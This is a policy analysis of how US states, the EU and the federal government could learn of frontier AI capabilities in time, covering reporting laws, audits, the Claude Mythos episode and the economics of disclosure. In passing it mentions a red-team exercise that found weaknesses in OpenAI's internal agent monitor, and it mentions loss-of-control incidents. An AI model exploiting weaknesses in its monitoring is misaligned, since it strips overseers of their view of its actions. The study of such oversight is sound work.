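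Even narrow projects can be useful. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. A company whose monitoring fails may not know what its models are doing, and so be unable to tell a government.

### Laws that could require access

California has begun building a system of outside assessment. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. A press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a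 state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As the release describes them, neither law requires developers to give these assessors access.

On November 18, the state's Government Operations Agency published a report recommending compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The agency also called for transparency into automated AI research and for the power to limit recursive self-improvement. Legislators soon turned many of these recommendations into bills.

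Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) describes AB 1, a bill dated December 7 that would strengthen SB 53. The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. The bill would also expand the definition of a serious incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Cal OES could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information relevant to an incident.

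AB 1 sets its threshold for a large developer at $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development. This would cover most of the well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test misses.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. The first could be the bill's most important change for a government following AI progress. If SB 53's other duties stayed in place, a company would have to cover recursive self-improvement in its framework and risk assessments, and state-assigned evaluators could check what it wrote. The effect would depend on how legislators defined recursive self-improvement. A company whose AI did most of its research under human direction might argue that this did not yet qualify.

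SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require large developers to publish a monthly report showing how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent reviewers would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the computing power that a company could use to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter.

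A monthly report would inform officials much sooner than an annual audit. If a company moved half its chips from serving customers to research, officials might learn of it within weeks. But the division of computing power shows how much a company invests in research, not how much of the research AI does or how good the results are. A company could automate most of its experiments while the percentages stayed the same.

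| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would companies have to report on automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | Law, from January 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Law | No such duty in the Governor's description |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No such duty in the Governor's description |
| California report of November 18 | Recommendations | Yes, if legislators adopted them |
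| California AB 1 | Proposal | Yes, at least where it could lead to recursive self-improvement |
| California SB 27 | Proposal | Partly, through monthly figures on computing for research |

Attorney General Rob Bonta supports both bills, but the legislature has not passed either. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, expects the session to begin in earnest on January 4, 2027, so legislators may change the bills considerably.

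### Cost, security and independence

Outside checks cost the largest companies little. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's working time. The $71 million in funding commitments METR raised over six months equals roughly nine hours of Anthropic's revenue. The expense would be a greater burden for smaller companies, but Illinois and AB 1 reserve their heaviest duties for large developers.

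Qualified evaluators may be harder to find than funding. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organizations have comparable experience. If Illinois required annual audits while California assigned its own evaluators, both states would need many of the same specialists. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a law allowed unqualified auditors, they could write reassuring reports of little value.

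Every outsider who learns a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

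Companies can reduce this danger by keeping the data on their own premises and devices, as OpenAI plans to do. Embedded evaluators may be safer in this respect than auditors who take copies away. But embedded evaluators still remember what they have seen, so a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit them, as it might an employee.

Independence is a harder problem, because an Illinois developer hires its own auditor, who may hope for the same contract next year. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company if it needs the company's permission to return. Some people also move between developers and evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

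METR's record gives some reason for confidence. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report in May and still received greater access later in the year. But this shows only that one company tolerated criticism from one evaluator. AB 1 would remove much of the pressure on evaluators by having the state assign them to companies, so a company could not invite a gentler evaluator the next time.

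Ajeya Cotra doubts that auditors can verify much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. She worries that the public will have to accept opaque judgments, which nobody can use to develop good standards.

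This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but it has less force when a government only wants to know how far a company has progressed. An evaluator doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to confirm when employees began using a model, what it scored on a test, or how much computing power was used to train it.

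## Whether the information reaches a government that can act on it

Developers must report to state emergency and financial agencies and to the AI Office in Brussels. None of these bodies can restrict American exports, classify research or prepare a military response. In the United States those powers belong to the federal government, and no federal AI law requires companies to tell it about their progress.

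### What the states may pass on

Section 22757.13(e) of SB 53 allows Cal OES and California's Attorney General to forward companies' incident reports and covered employees' warnings to the federal government, but it doesn't mention the confidential internal-use summaries. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid Cal OES from sharing a summary, but the agency must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". Because the section lists the other reports and omits the summaries, a cautious lawyer would probably advise Cal OES not to send one to the federal government.

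This is the reverse of what a government following AI progress needs. Incident reports cover accidents, which a company may never have, while the summaries are the only regular reports California gets on models that stay inside a company.

New York's law is much better on this point. The New York State Senate's final text lets the new oversight office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a term that seems broad enough to include federal agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the sharing power mentions only incident reports. Before sharing a report, New York officials may consider the risks to trade secrets and national security but don't have to, whereas officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" them.

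Once New York's law takes effect, the federal government could get information from New York that California may not be able to provide. But the law wouldn't cover a research model that a company kept entirely out of New York, so the state's office would have no information about that model to forward.

The Illinois General Assembly allowed state officials to forward only incident reports. They cannot forward employees' warnings or the summaries, although a covered employee may write to a federal authority directly. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because they think assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They warn that this information will be much less useful if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois."

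| Report | California | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | May go to the federal government | May go to other governmental entities | May go to the federal government |
| Internal-use summary | Not on the list | May go to other governmental entities | Not on the list |
| Employee's warning to the state | May go to the federal government | The act creates no such report | Not on the list |

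No state has to forward anything to the federal government, and none sets a deadline for deciding whether to do so. If New York did forward a summary, the company might worry that it would become public. New York exempts forwarded reports from its own public records law, but a federal agency would have to rely on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold one.

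In all three states, officials can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, so reports would go directly to the federal government. New York would still receive a copy of each report when the federal authorities do. In California and New York, this arrangement covers only incident reports, so companies would still send their internal-use summaries to the state.

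### Who would read the reports

Someone at the agency that receives a report has to notice that it matters. Cal OES is large, but it mostly deals with other kinds of emergency. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) puts the agency's staff at 1,914 positions and its 2026–27 budget at $3 billion, about $2.4 billion of which goes to special programs and grants, including disaster funding.

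In 2025, California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight people to review incident reports, conduct investigations and enforce an earlier version of SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. They would be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with help from outside consultants. In 2026, the EU's AI Office had about five times as many people working on AI safety.

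The portal for SB 53 reports is on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), part of Cal OES. Cal-CSIC's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) came out on April 28, three weeks after Anthropic announced the model. It gave public bodies practical advice, such as patching critical flaws faster and separating their networks so that intruders can't move around easily. It also gave the date of the announcement as April 14, a week after the actual date.

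The bulletin listed a document published by Anthropic, two cybersecurity companies and Reuters as its sources. The center couldn't have quoted a confidential summary in a public bulletin, so the list doesn't show whether Anthropic had sent the state one. The bulletin suggests that California has people who can explain what a hacking model means for a water utility or a county office, but judging whether a model gives its owner a decisive lead in AI research takes different expertise.

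New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the offices responsible should depend less on state budgets. This could help the offices hire specialists, though the companies they oversee would be competing for the same people. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states will often have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle national security matters.

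### From Brussels to Washington

The European Union's AI Office may receive the most detailed reports, including descriptions of a company's future models. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials must protect trade secrets and delete data once they no longer need it. Paragraph 5 lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", but only where necessary and only with countries that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality.

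Arnold and Llerena recommend using this provision to share selected information with the United States. In July 2026 they wrote that the two sides would still have to set up a system for doing so.

Read strictly, the word "regulatory" could also prevent the Commission from sending a report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the National Security Agency (NSA). CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, is the federal office that tests AI models, but it doesn't regulate companies. The NSA, which understands hacking better than any regulator, is an intelligence agency. The Commission might have to send the report to another American body, which would then need permission to pass it on.

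European officials may therefore know more about an American company's next model than any American official has a right to know. Asking the company would be more natural for the US government than asking the EU for an American company's secrets, but the company can refuse a federal request that no law requires it to answer, whereas it risks a large fine if it misleads the EU's AI Office.

### What Washington learns directly

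For a little over a year, the federal government used an existing law to require AI companies to report on their largest models. President Biden's order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to give the Department of Commerce their safety-test results and tell it about current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how those weights were protected.

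In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports on training runs planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

Under this system, federal officials would have known about a huge training run before it began, even if the company never meant to sell the model. They would have learned only its size at first, but they could have asked what it was for and watched for the test results. CSIS notes that the order inspired the computing thresholds in the state bills. The state laws, however, do not require companies to give notice of planned training.

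The federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary and focus on models that are nearly ready for sale. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, participating companies can give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

A 30-day window before release is useful for finding dangerous flaws in a product, but it opens late for learning about a lead. For Mythos 5.2, a full 30-day window would have opened on October 10, at least 17 days after METR tested the model. It would never have opened for a model like OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never planned to release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

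The September accord between the White House and AI companies relies mainly on the companies' own controls. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could well come across a powerful unreleased model, but the steps Reuters describes do not include telling the government about it.

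### How officials learned of Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is the best available test of what happens when federal officials hear about a model early. Before Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, the company had been briefing the Department of Commerce, "a broader array of actors" and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's power plants, banks and other essential systems, according to a company official quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The official wouldn't say whether the Pentagon had also been briefed.

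Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) adds that the briefings included CAISI and covered how people could use Mythos for both attack and defense. The official said that bringing the government in early "was a priority from the start". But neither article dates the first briefing, so officials may have had months of warning or only days.

No AI law required Anthropic to brief government officials. Its reporting duties under SB 53 were to the public and Cal OES, and it had entered its existing agreement with CAISI voluntarily. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described the briefings as company policy. "The government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Cyber Daily, and he promised to tell officials about the next models too.

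Officials handled the information in a much less orderly way. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The White House had also told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the dispute had made Mythos a "hot potato" for Trump officials.

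Agencies started asking whether they were allowed to use Mythos, and the White House budget office replied that it was looking into it. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model by April 19, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was trying to blacklist Anthropic. On April 21, CISA still didn't have access, according to Axios, though more than 40 companies and organizations did. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's models while another worked to spread them through the government.

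Defense One (2026) reported that CISA got full access only around June, and even then the White House had not set clear rules for using the model.

That was roughly two months after the announcement, which is a long time in this field. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to match Mythos in six to 18 months. Clark said similar systems would arrive "in a few months", and that Chinese models anyone could download would follow a year to 18 months later, according to Fortune (2026). If Graham's low estimate of six months was right, CISA spent about a third of Anthropic's lead waiting for access.

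### Was knowledge or willingness scarcer?

In April, the government mainly lacked agreement about what to do. Officials at several agencies knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do, and at least one agency had the model itself. Another confidential report to California's government would not have settled the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

However, some of the hesitation came from not knowing whether to believe the company. One administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The same official thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model to learn where the frontier was. An official warned by a company that is suing the government has some reason to suspect a sales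 pitch. Test results from a federal laboratory, or from an evaluator the company hadn't chosen, would have been harder to dismiss.

By June, the administration was willing to act forcefully. On June 12, 66 days after the announcement, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to CSIS, the order blocked access for people who weren't US citizens. An online service can't easily check every user's citizenship, which may be why Anthropic suspended the models altogether. It restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the withdrawal and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

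The federal government didn't need a new law to restrict a frontier model. It needed to know about the model and to decide that restricting it was worth a dispute, which took about two months. Knowing was the easier part because Anthropic volunteered the information. Graham told Axios that the company had been testing Mythos internally and with an even smaller group, and had never formally planned to release it to everyone. If Anthropic had quietly kept the model for its own use, officials would have had nothing to argue about in April.

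### If Washington overrides the state laws

The Trump administration has tried several ways to remove state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state laws interfered with its work. An order in December 2025 created a task force to sue states and outlined restrictions on their federal funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law to replace the state ones.

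An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree. If Congress overrode SB 53, California could not object that its law was stricter, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The draft Great American AI Act might override parts of SB 53 for three years.

The federal government would lose little information at first, because it gets so little from the states now. California probably doesn't forward the summaries it receives, and New York's office hasn't received any. The most immediate loss would be the legal protection for safety staff who write directly to a federal authority about a danger that doesn't involve breaking a law. Their reports are the only way under SB 53 that the federal government can learn about an unreleased model without a state official deciding to forward the information.

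Washington would also lose the chance to use New York's power to share information just as that power was about to take effect. Companies would no longer have to report regularly to any American agency on the risks of their internal models, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois might never take place. The EU's rules, the voluntary agreements with CAISI and the disclosures that securities law requires would survive.

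A federal law could more than make up for this if it required companies to send their internal-use summaries to CAISI and give notice of large training runs, as the 2023 order did, and let CAISI share both with the security agencies. The federal government would then know far more than it does today, and companies would write one set of reports instead of three.

CSIS thinks Congress could build on what the states have tried. It found four measures in nearly every law and proposal it compared: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These are a reasonable basis for a safety law. But if Congress adopted only those four, the confidential reports on unreleased models would disappear, though companies would keep publishing general accounts of their procedures.

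If Congress overrode the state laws or a court struck them down before a replacement was in place, there could be no compulsory reports on internal models for a year or more. Anthropic took only about seven months to get from the first announcement of Mythos to its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

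## How much still depends on a company's choice to disclose

A company's decision to tell the government about a decisive capability matters only if officials would otherwise have found out too late. Let q be the chance that a government able to act would learn in time even if the company volunteered nothing. The government might learn from a compulsory report, an employee, an accident or an auditor. A voluntary disclosure that officials received early and believed would raise this chance to 1, an increase of 1 − q. The company's choice therefore matters little when q is 0.9 and a great deal when q is 0.1.

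### Combining several weak channels

Nobody has the data to estimate q, but made-up numbers can show how it behaves. Suppose all three state laws are fully in force, including the Illinois audit, and four channels have these chances of informing the government in time:

- an internal-use summary: 0.2;
- an incident report: 0.1;
- a warning from an employee: 0.2;
- a compulsory audit: 0.1.

If the channels are independent, the government stays ignorant only when all four fail:

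q = 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.5184 ≈ 0.48

A voluntary disclosure would then add about 0.52. No single channel is better than one in five, but together they reach nearly even odds.

In practice, three of the four would often fail together because the company writes the summary, decides whether an incident qualifies for a report, and keeps most of the records an auditor reads. Suppose the company's internal assessment is frank half the time, and these three channels work only when it is. To keep the same average chances, their chances in the frank cases must double to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The chance that at least one of them works is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.31. Adding the employee brings q to about 0.45. If the assessment is frank only a fifth of the time, q drops to 0.36.

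A bigger problem is that q, by definition, describes a company that has decided not to disclose voluntarily, and such a company is less likely than others to write a frank assessment. If its assessments are never frank, only the 0.2 probability from the employee remains, and a voluntary disclosure would add 0.8. An average over all companies therefore overstates what the rules achieve in the cases that matter most.

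A voluntary disclosure can also fail if officials don't believe it. One official dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos as "fear tactics". If officials believed and acted on such a disclosure three times out of four, it would add 0.75 × 0.52, or about 0.39, in the independent case.

### What would arrive during a 180-day secret

Suppose a model reaches a decisive capability on day 0 and the company releases it on day 180. The company filed its last quarterly summary just before day 0, so the next one is due around day 90.

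| Day | What the government could receive | What it would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Internal-use summary, sent to a state agency | The company considers the risk of catastrophe from its own use of the model low |
| 150 | Federal access to the model, if the company agrees | How well the model can hack, from the government's own tests |
| 180 | Public transparency report | The model's intended uses, with summaries of the company's risk assessments and their results |

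The European Commission might have received notice of the training run before day 0, but that notice would mainly show that the model was large.

The federal step comes from President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order covers only models that pass a threshold for hacking ability, so a model that could run a research department but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The Treasury sets the threshold through a classified process with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

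Federal access could begin before day 150. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the federal access period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to "trusted partners", which may be earlier than its public release. If those partners got the model on day 140, federal testing could start on day 110. SB 53 would require the transparency report by day 140, unless the partners were mainly evaluating the model.

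Whether these disclosures come in time depends on how long the company's lead lasts and how quickly the government acts. Washington imposed export controls 66 days after Anthropic publicly announced Mythos. If it needed that long again and the lead lasted 180 days, officials would have to know about it by day 114. Only the summary would reach a government office by then, and California may not be able to forward it to Washington.

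The order of events changes with the length of the secret:

| Time from capability to release | First summary due by | Federal access from | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 90 | Day 0 | Day 30 |
| 60 days | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| 180 days | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| 365 days | Day 90 | Day 335 | Day 365 |
| Never released | Day 90 | None | None |

If a company holds a model back only briefly, the summary may be the last disclosure to arrive, as could have happened with Claude Mythos 5.2. Summaries are useful mainly for models held back for more than about four months, but on an annual schedule the first one might not arrive until day 365. The company chooses both the filing schedule and the release date, so it influences every date in the table.

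### When silence gives a company away

Economists have studied the similar question of whether a seller who knows a product's quality will reveal it to buyers who don't since the early 1980s. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples after the sale.

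If someone selling a box of apples doesn't say how many it holds, a rational buyer assumes it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer assumes the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so the seller does best by disclosing the true number. Economists call this "unraveling".

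*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a more general model, and mentions a regulated company trying to influence a regulator as one possible case. Milgrom calls the audience's attitude "extreme skepticism".

A company that fears government control has reason to hide a decisive capability, but also to reveal that its models are ordinary if they are. Companies with ordinary models could show officials their best systems and be left alone. Officials could then assume that any company that refused was hiding something.

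Without a regular reporting deadline, officials can't tell whether a silent company is concealing a result or just hasn't sent it yet. With a quarterly deadline, they can notice when a result is overdue, if they know that the company had something to report.

SB 53 bans false statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework. In Grossman's model, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, because honest sellers reveal everything anyway. But their statements have to be precise enough to check. A doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", to use his example, is hard to verify because "best" has no exact meaning. The claim that a model's catastrophic risk is low has much the same weakness.

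So an official could learn more by asking a precise question, such as whether any model in the company does more than half the work on its experiments. SB 53's ban probably wouldn't cover a false answer, but a separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to federal officials about a material matter. The same question would therefore come closer to meeting Grossman's conditions if a federal agency asked it, though the company could still refuse to answer.

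Milgrom also considered an audience that can take in only a few of the seller's facts. In that case, the seller reports the most favorable ones. An official reading a company's summary is in roughly the same position as that audience. If the company ran 40 tests and the summary describes five, a skeptical official should assume that each of the other 35 looks no better than the worst of the five. But the official can do this only if they know there were 40 tests, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to disclose that number.

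Unraveling also depends on companies with ordinary models coming forward, and they may not want to prove that they are behind. Investors pay for the prospect of a lead, so news that would reassure the government could frighten shareholders if it leaked. A company may also be unsure whether officials would welcome a breakthrough or restrict it. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that a sender who doesn't know what the audience wants may do best to say nothing. Those at the top of a field can stay silent too. Bond and Zeng cite a finding that the highest-rated restaurants don't display their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones do so to stand out from those below them.

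Skepticism also encourages disclosure only if it has consequences for the party that stays silent. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty will pay less for it, but Cal OES has little comparable leverage over a company it suspects of withholding information.

### When silence proves little

Buyers can draw firm conclusions from a seller's silence only if they are sure the seller knows the answer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. Later economists built on one of them, that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information.

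Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that the unraveling stops when some sellers have no information to disclose and can't prove it. Buyers then can't assume that every silent seller is the worst, so sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

Even slight doubt about whether a company has assessed its models makes its silence much less informative. Suppose officials initially put the chance that the company has a decisive capability at 10%. Suppose also that the company discloses an assessment that found no such capability, which officials can verify, but stays silent if it found one or made no assessment. If officials are certain that the company made an assessment, they can conclude from its silence that it has the capability. If they are only 90% sure, the chance that it has the capability is 53%, and if they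 are 50% sure, it is 18%.

Under SB 53, a company that made no assessment may have nothing to send to Cal OES. If no summary arrives, the office may not be able to tell whether the company skipped the assessment, chose a longer schedule or broke the law.

A small amendment could remove some of this doubt by requiring every large developer to file each quarter, even if it had nothing to report, and to list the models its staff were using and say which of them it had assessed. A false entry would be a violation if the legislature extended the ban on false statements to cover these filings. This would bring the rules closer to Milgrom's strongest assumption, that the audience can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

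A decisive capability differs from Dye's 1985 case because disclosing it could well change a company's future earnings. Rivals might copy the method, or the government might restrict the product. Confidential reporting greatly reduces the risk of copying but not the risk of restriction.

### Do the rules replace the company's choice?

On the most favorable view, the laws have already made governments less dependent on voluntary disclosure. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) states in its findings that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. A legal duty adds little for companies that would have reported anyway and most for secretive ones, which are the companies that make q important. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step", and on that view a low q in the first year would not show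 that the approach had failed.

The opposing view is that a secretive company required to report still decides what there is to report. Arnold and Llerena share the worry that, without minimum standards for assessments, such a company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. Even a careful company has a lot of freedom in how it words a report, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

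Which view is right depends largely on the kind of capability. If a model is dangerous because it can hack or help make weapons, the company will find it hard to write an honest risk assessment without mentioning this. It would risk breaking the ban on false statements if it played the danger down, and its safety staff would have some legal protection if they reported it. But none of the state duties directly requires a company to disclose a large lead in automated research, and most of the people who would know about one are not covered employees. For that kind of capability, q is probably close to what it was before 2025, and the company's choice remains decisive.

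### Do the rules change the choice?

The laws could also work indirectly, by making companies more willing to disclose. Suppose a company gains B by keeping a capability secret and loses C if the government finds out, which happens with probability q. The company benefits from concealment only if B is greater than q × C. If q is 0.2, C must be more than five times B to deter the company. If q is 0.48, C need only be just over twice B. Rules that let the government find out for itself only half the time could persuade some companies to disclose before they are found out.

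The rules also make voluntary disclosure easier. A company that has written a summary for California can send a copy to a federal agency with almost no extra work. From January 2027, New York will be able to forward summaries to other governments, so a company might prefer to tell federal officials itself and explain the news. A company also gives up less of an advantage by disclosing when its rivals have to file similar reports.

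But C has to be large, and a fine of at most $1 million per violation is too small. The more serious threat is that an angry government might restrict the company's products or cancel its contracts. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is discouraging, because it briefed officials about Mythos early and still faced export controls. Companies will benefit from candor only if officials treat those that volunteer information visibly better than those that conceal it, and none of the three state laws guarantees that.

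Higher penalties might help less than one would expect. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2015), an earlier draft of the 2017 article, models a seller who must pay damages if an investigator discovers that he hid bad news. The damages are a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. Suppose silence earns the seller an extra $10 million, and he has a 20% chance of being caught and owing twice that amount. His expected damages are $4 million, so he still gains by keeping quiet.

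Dye found that, over a wide range of conditions, raising the multiple makes sellers disclose less often. Buyers know they may receive compensation later, so they pay more for a product whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable.

This result doesn't transfer directly to AI, because nobody would compensate the government for learning about a decisive lead too late. But officials might still relax for a similar reason. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) found that the threat of lawsuits for hiding bad news discourages companies from publishing good news. As the title suggests, an audience that expects the law to bring out bad news can treat silence as reassuring. If officials assume that SB 53 would have alerted them to anything important, they may be less curious about an uneventful year of summaries, even though the law doesn't require companies to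 report a research lead. Marinovic and Varas still think stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out.

### Could reporting duties make things worse?

A duty to report could reduce what companies know about their own models by discouraging them from testing. Suppose a company could test whether its research model is dangerous, and good and bad results are equally likely. A good result would bring in $10 million of new business, and a bad one would cost $12 million if officials learned of it. If the company can keep a bad result to itself, the test is worth $5 million on average. If it has to report either result, it loses $1 million on average, before paying for the test.

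Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, prove a more careful version of this for companies that aren't liable for the harm their products cause. Their model, unlike the example, includes the suspicion that a company's silence arouses, and companies still learn less about their products when disclosure is compulsory. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had called the effect paradoxical, because in their model a seller tests and discloses unless the law makes disclosure compulsory. According to *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018), tougher enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information.

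Polinsky and Shavell conclude that voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better for society, because companies that test more will have more good news to share. This is a weak argument for letting AI companies choose what to disclose, because a government looking for a decisive capability needs the results that a reluctant company would withhold. Additional tests are of little use to the government if their worrying results stay secret.

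Regulators could remove the incentive by specifying every test, but they rarely know enough to do so. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps.

Unlike the companies in these models, AI companies have to measure what their AI systems can do in order to train, price and sell them, so a reporting duty is unlikely to stop them from measuring. They could more easily avoid writing a document that connects those abilities to a possible catastrophe. Legislators could therefore ask for records that companies produce anyway, like those METR used at Anthropic.

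Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to reduce companies' incentive to do fewer assessments. Companies could report on a regular schedule rather than at each release, which, as METR has argued, would remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. The law could also let companies report anonymously in combined figures, so that none is punished for finding a problem. Anonymous reporting would suit a study of common accidents, but a government trying to detect a decisive lead needs to know which company has it.

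Companies might also tell officials only what the law requires. Franke and Simons (2023) warn in *Enforcement and disclosure* that enforcing disclosure rules can have unintended effects on what companies volunteer. SB 53 encourages developers to publish more than the minimum but doesn't reward them for it. It may even discourage them slightly, because any additional statement about catastrophic risk could turn out to be misleading. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith limits this risk, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company not to volunteer anything.

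A new reporting duty could reduce the government's chance of learning about frontier AI progress in time if it makes companies more guarded. Let v be the chance that a company volunteers the information, and q the chance that the government learns of it in time if the company doesn't. The total chance is then v + (1 − v)q. Suppose v is 0.6 and q is 0.2, for a total of 0.68. If the new duty raises q to 0.3 but v falls to 0.5, the total drops to 0.65. With these numbers, the duty helps only if v stays above about 0.54.

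There is no clear sign of such a retreat so far. In the first 11 months of SB 53, OpenAI described its part in the attack on Hugging Face, although a state official later said no report was due. Anthropic published far more about its research than the law required. But both companies were under intense scrutiny, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Otherwise they might have said less, and officials would have had trouble noticing because they don't know what the companies leave out.
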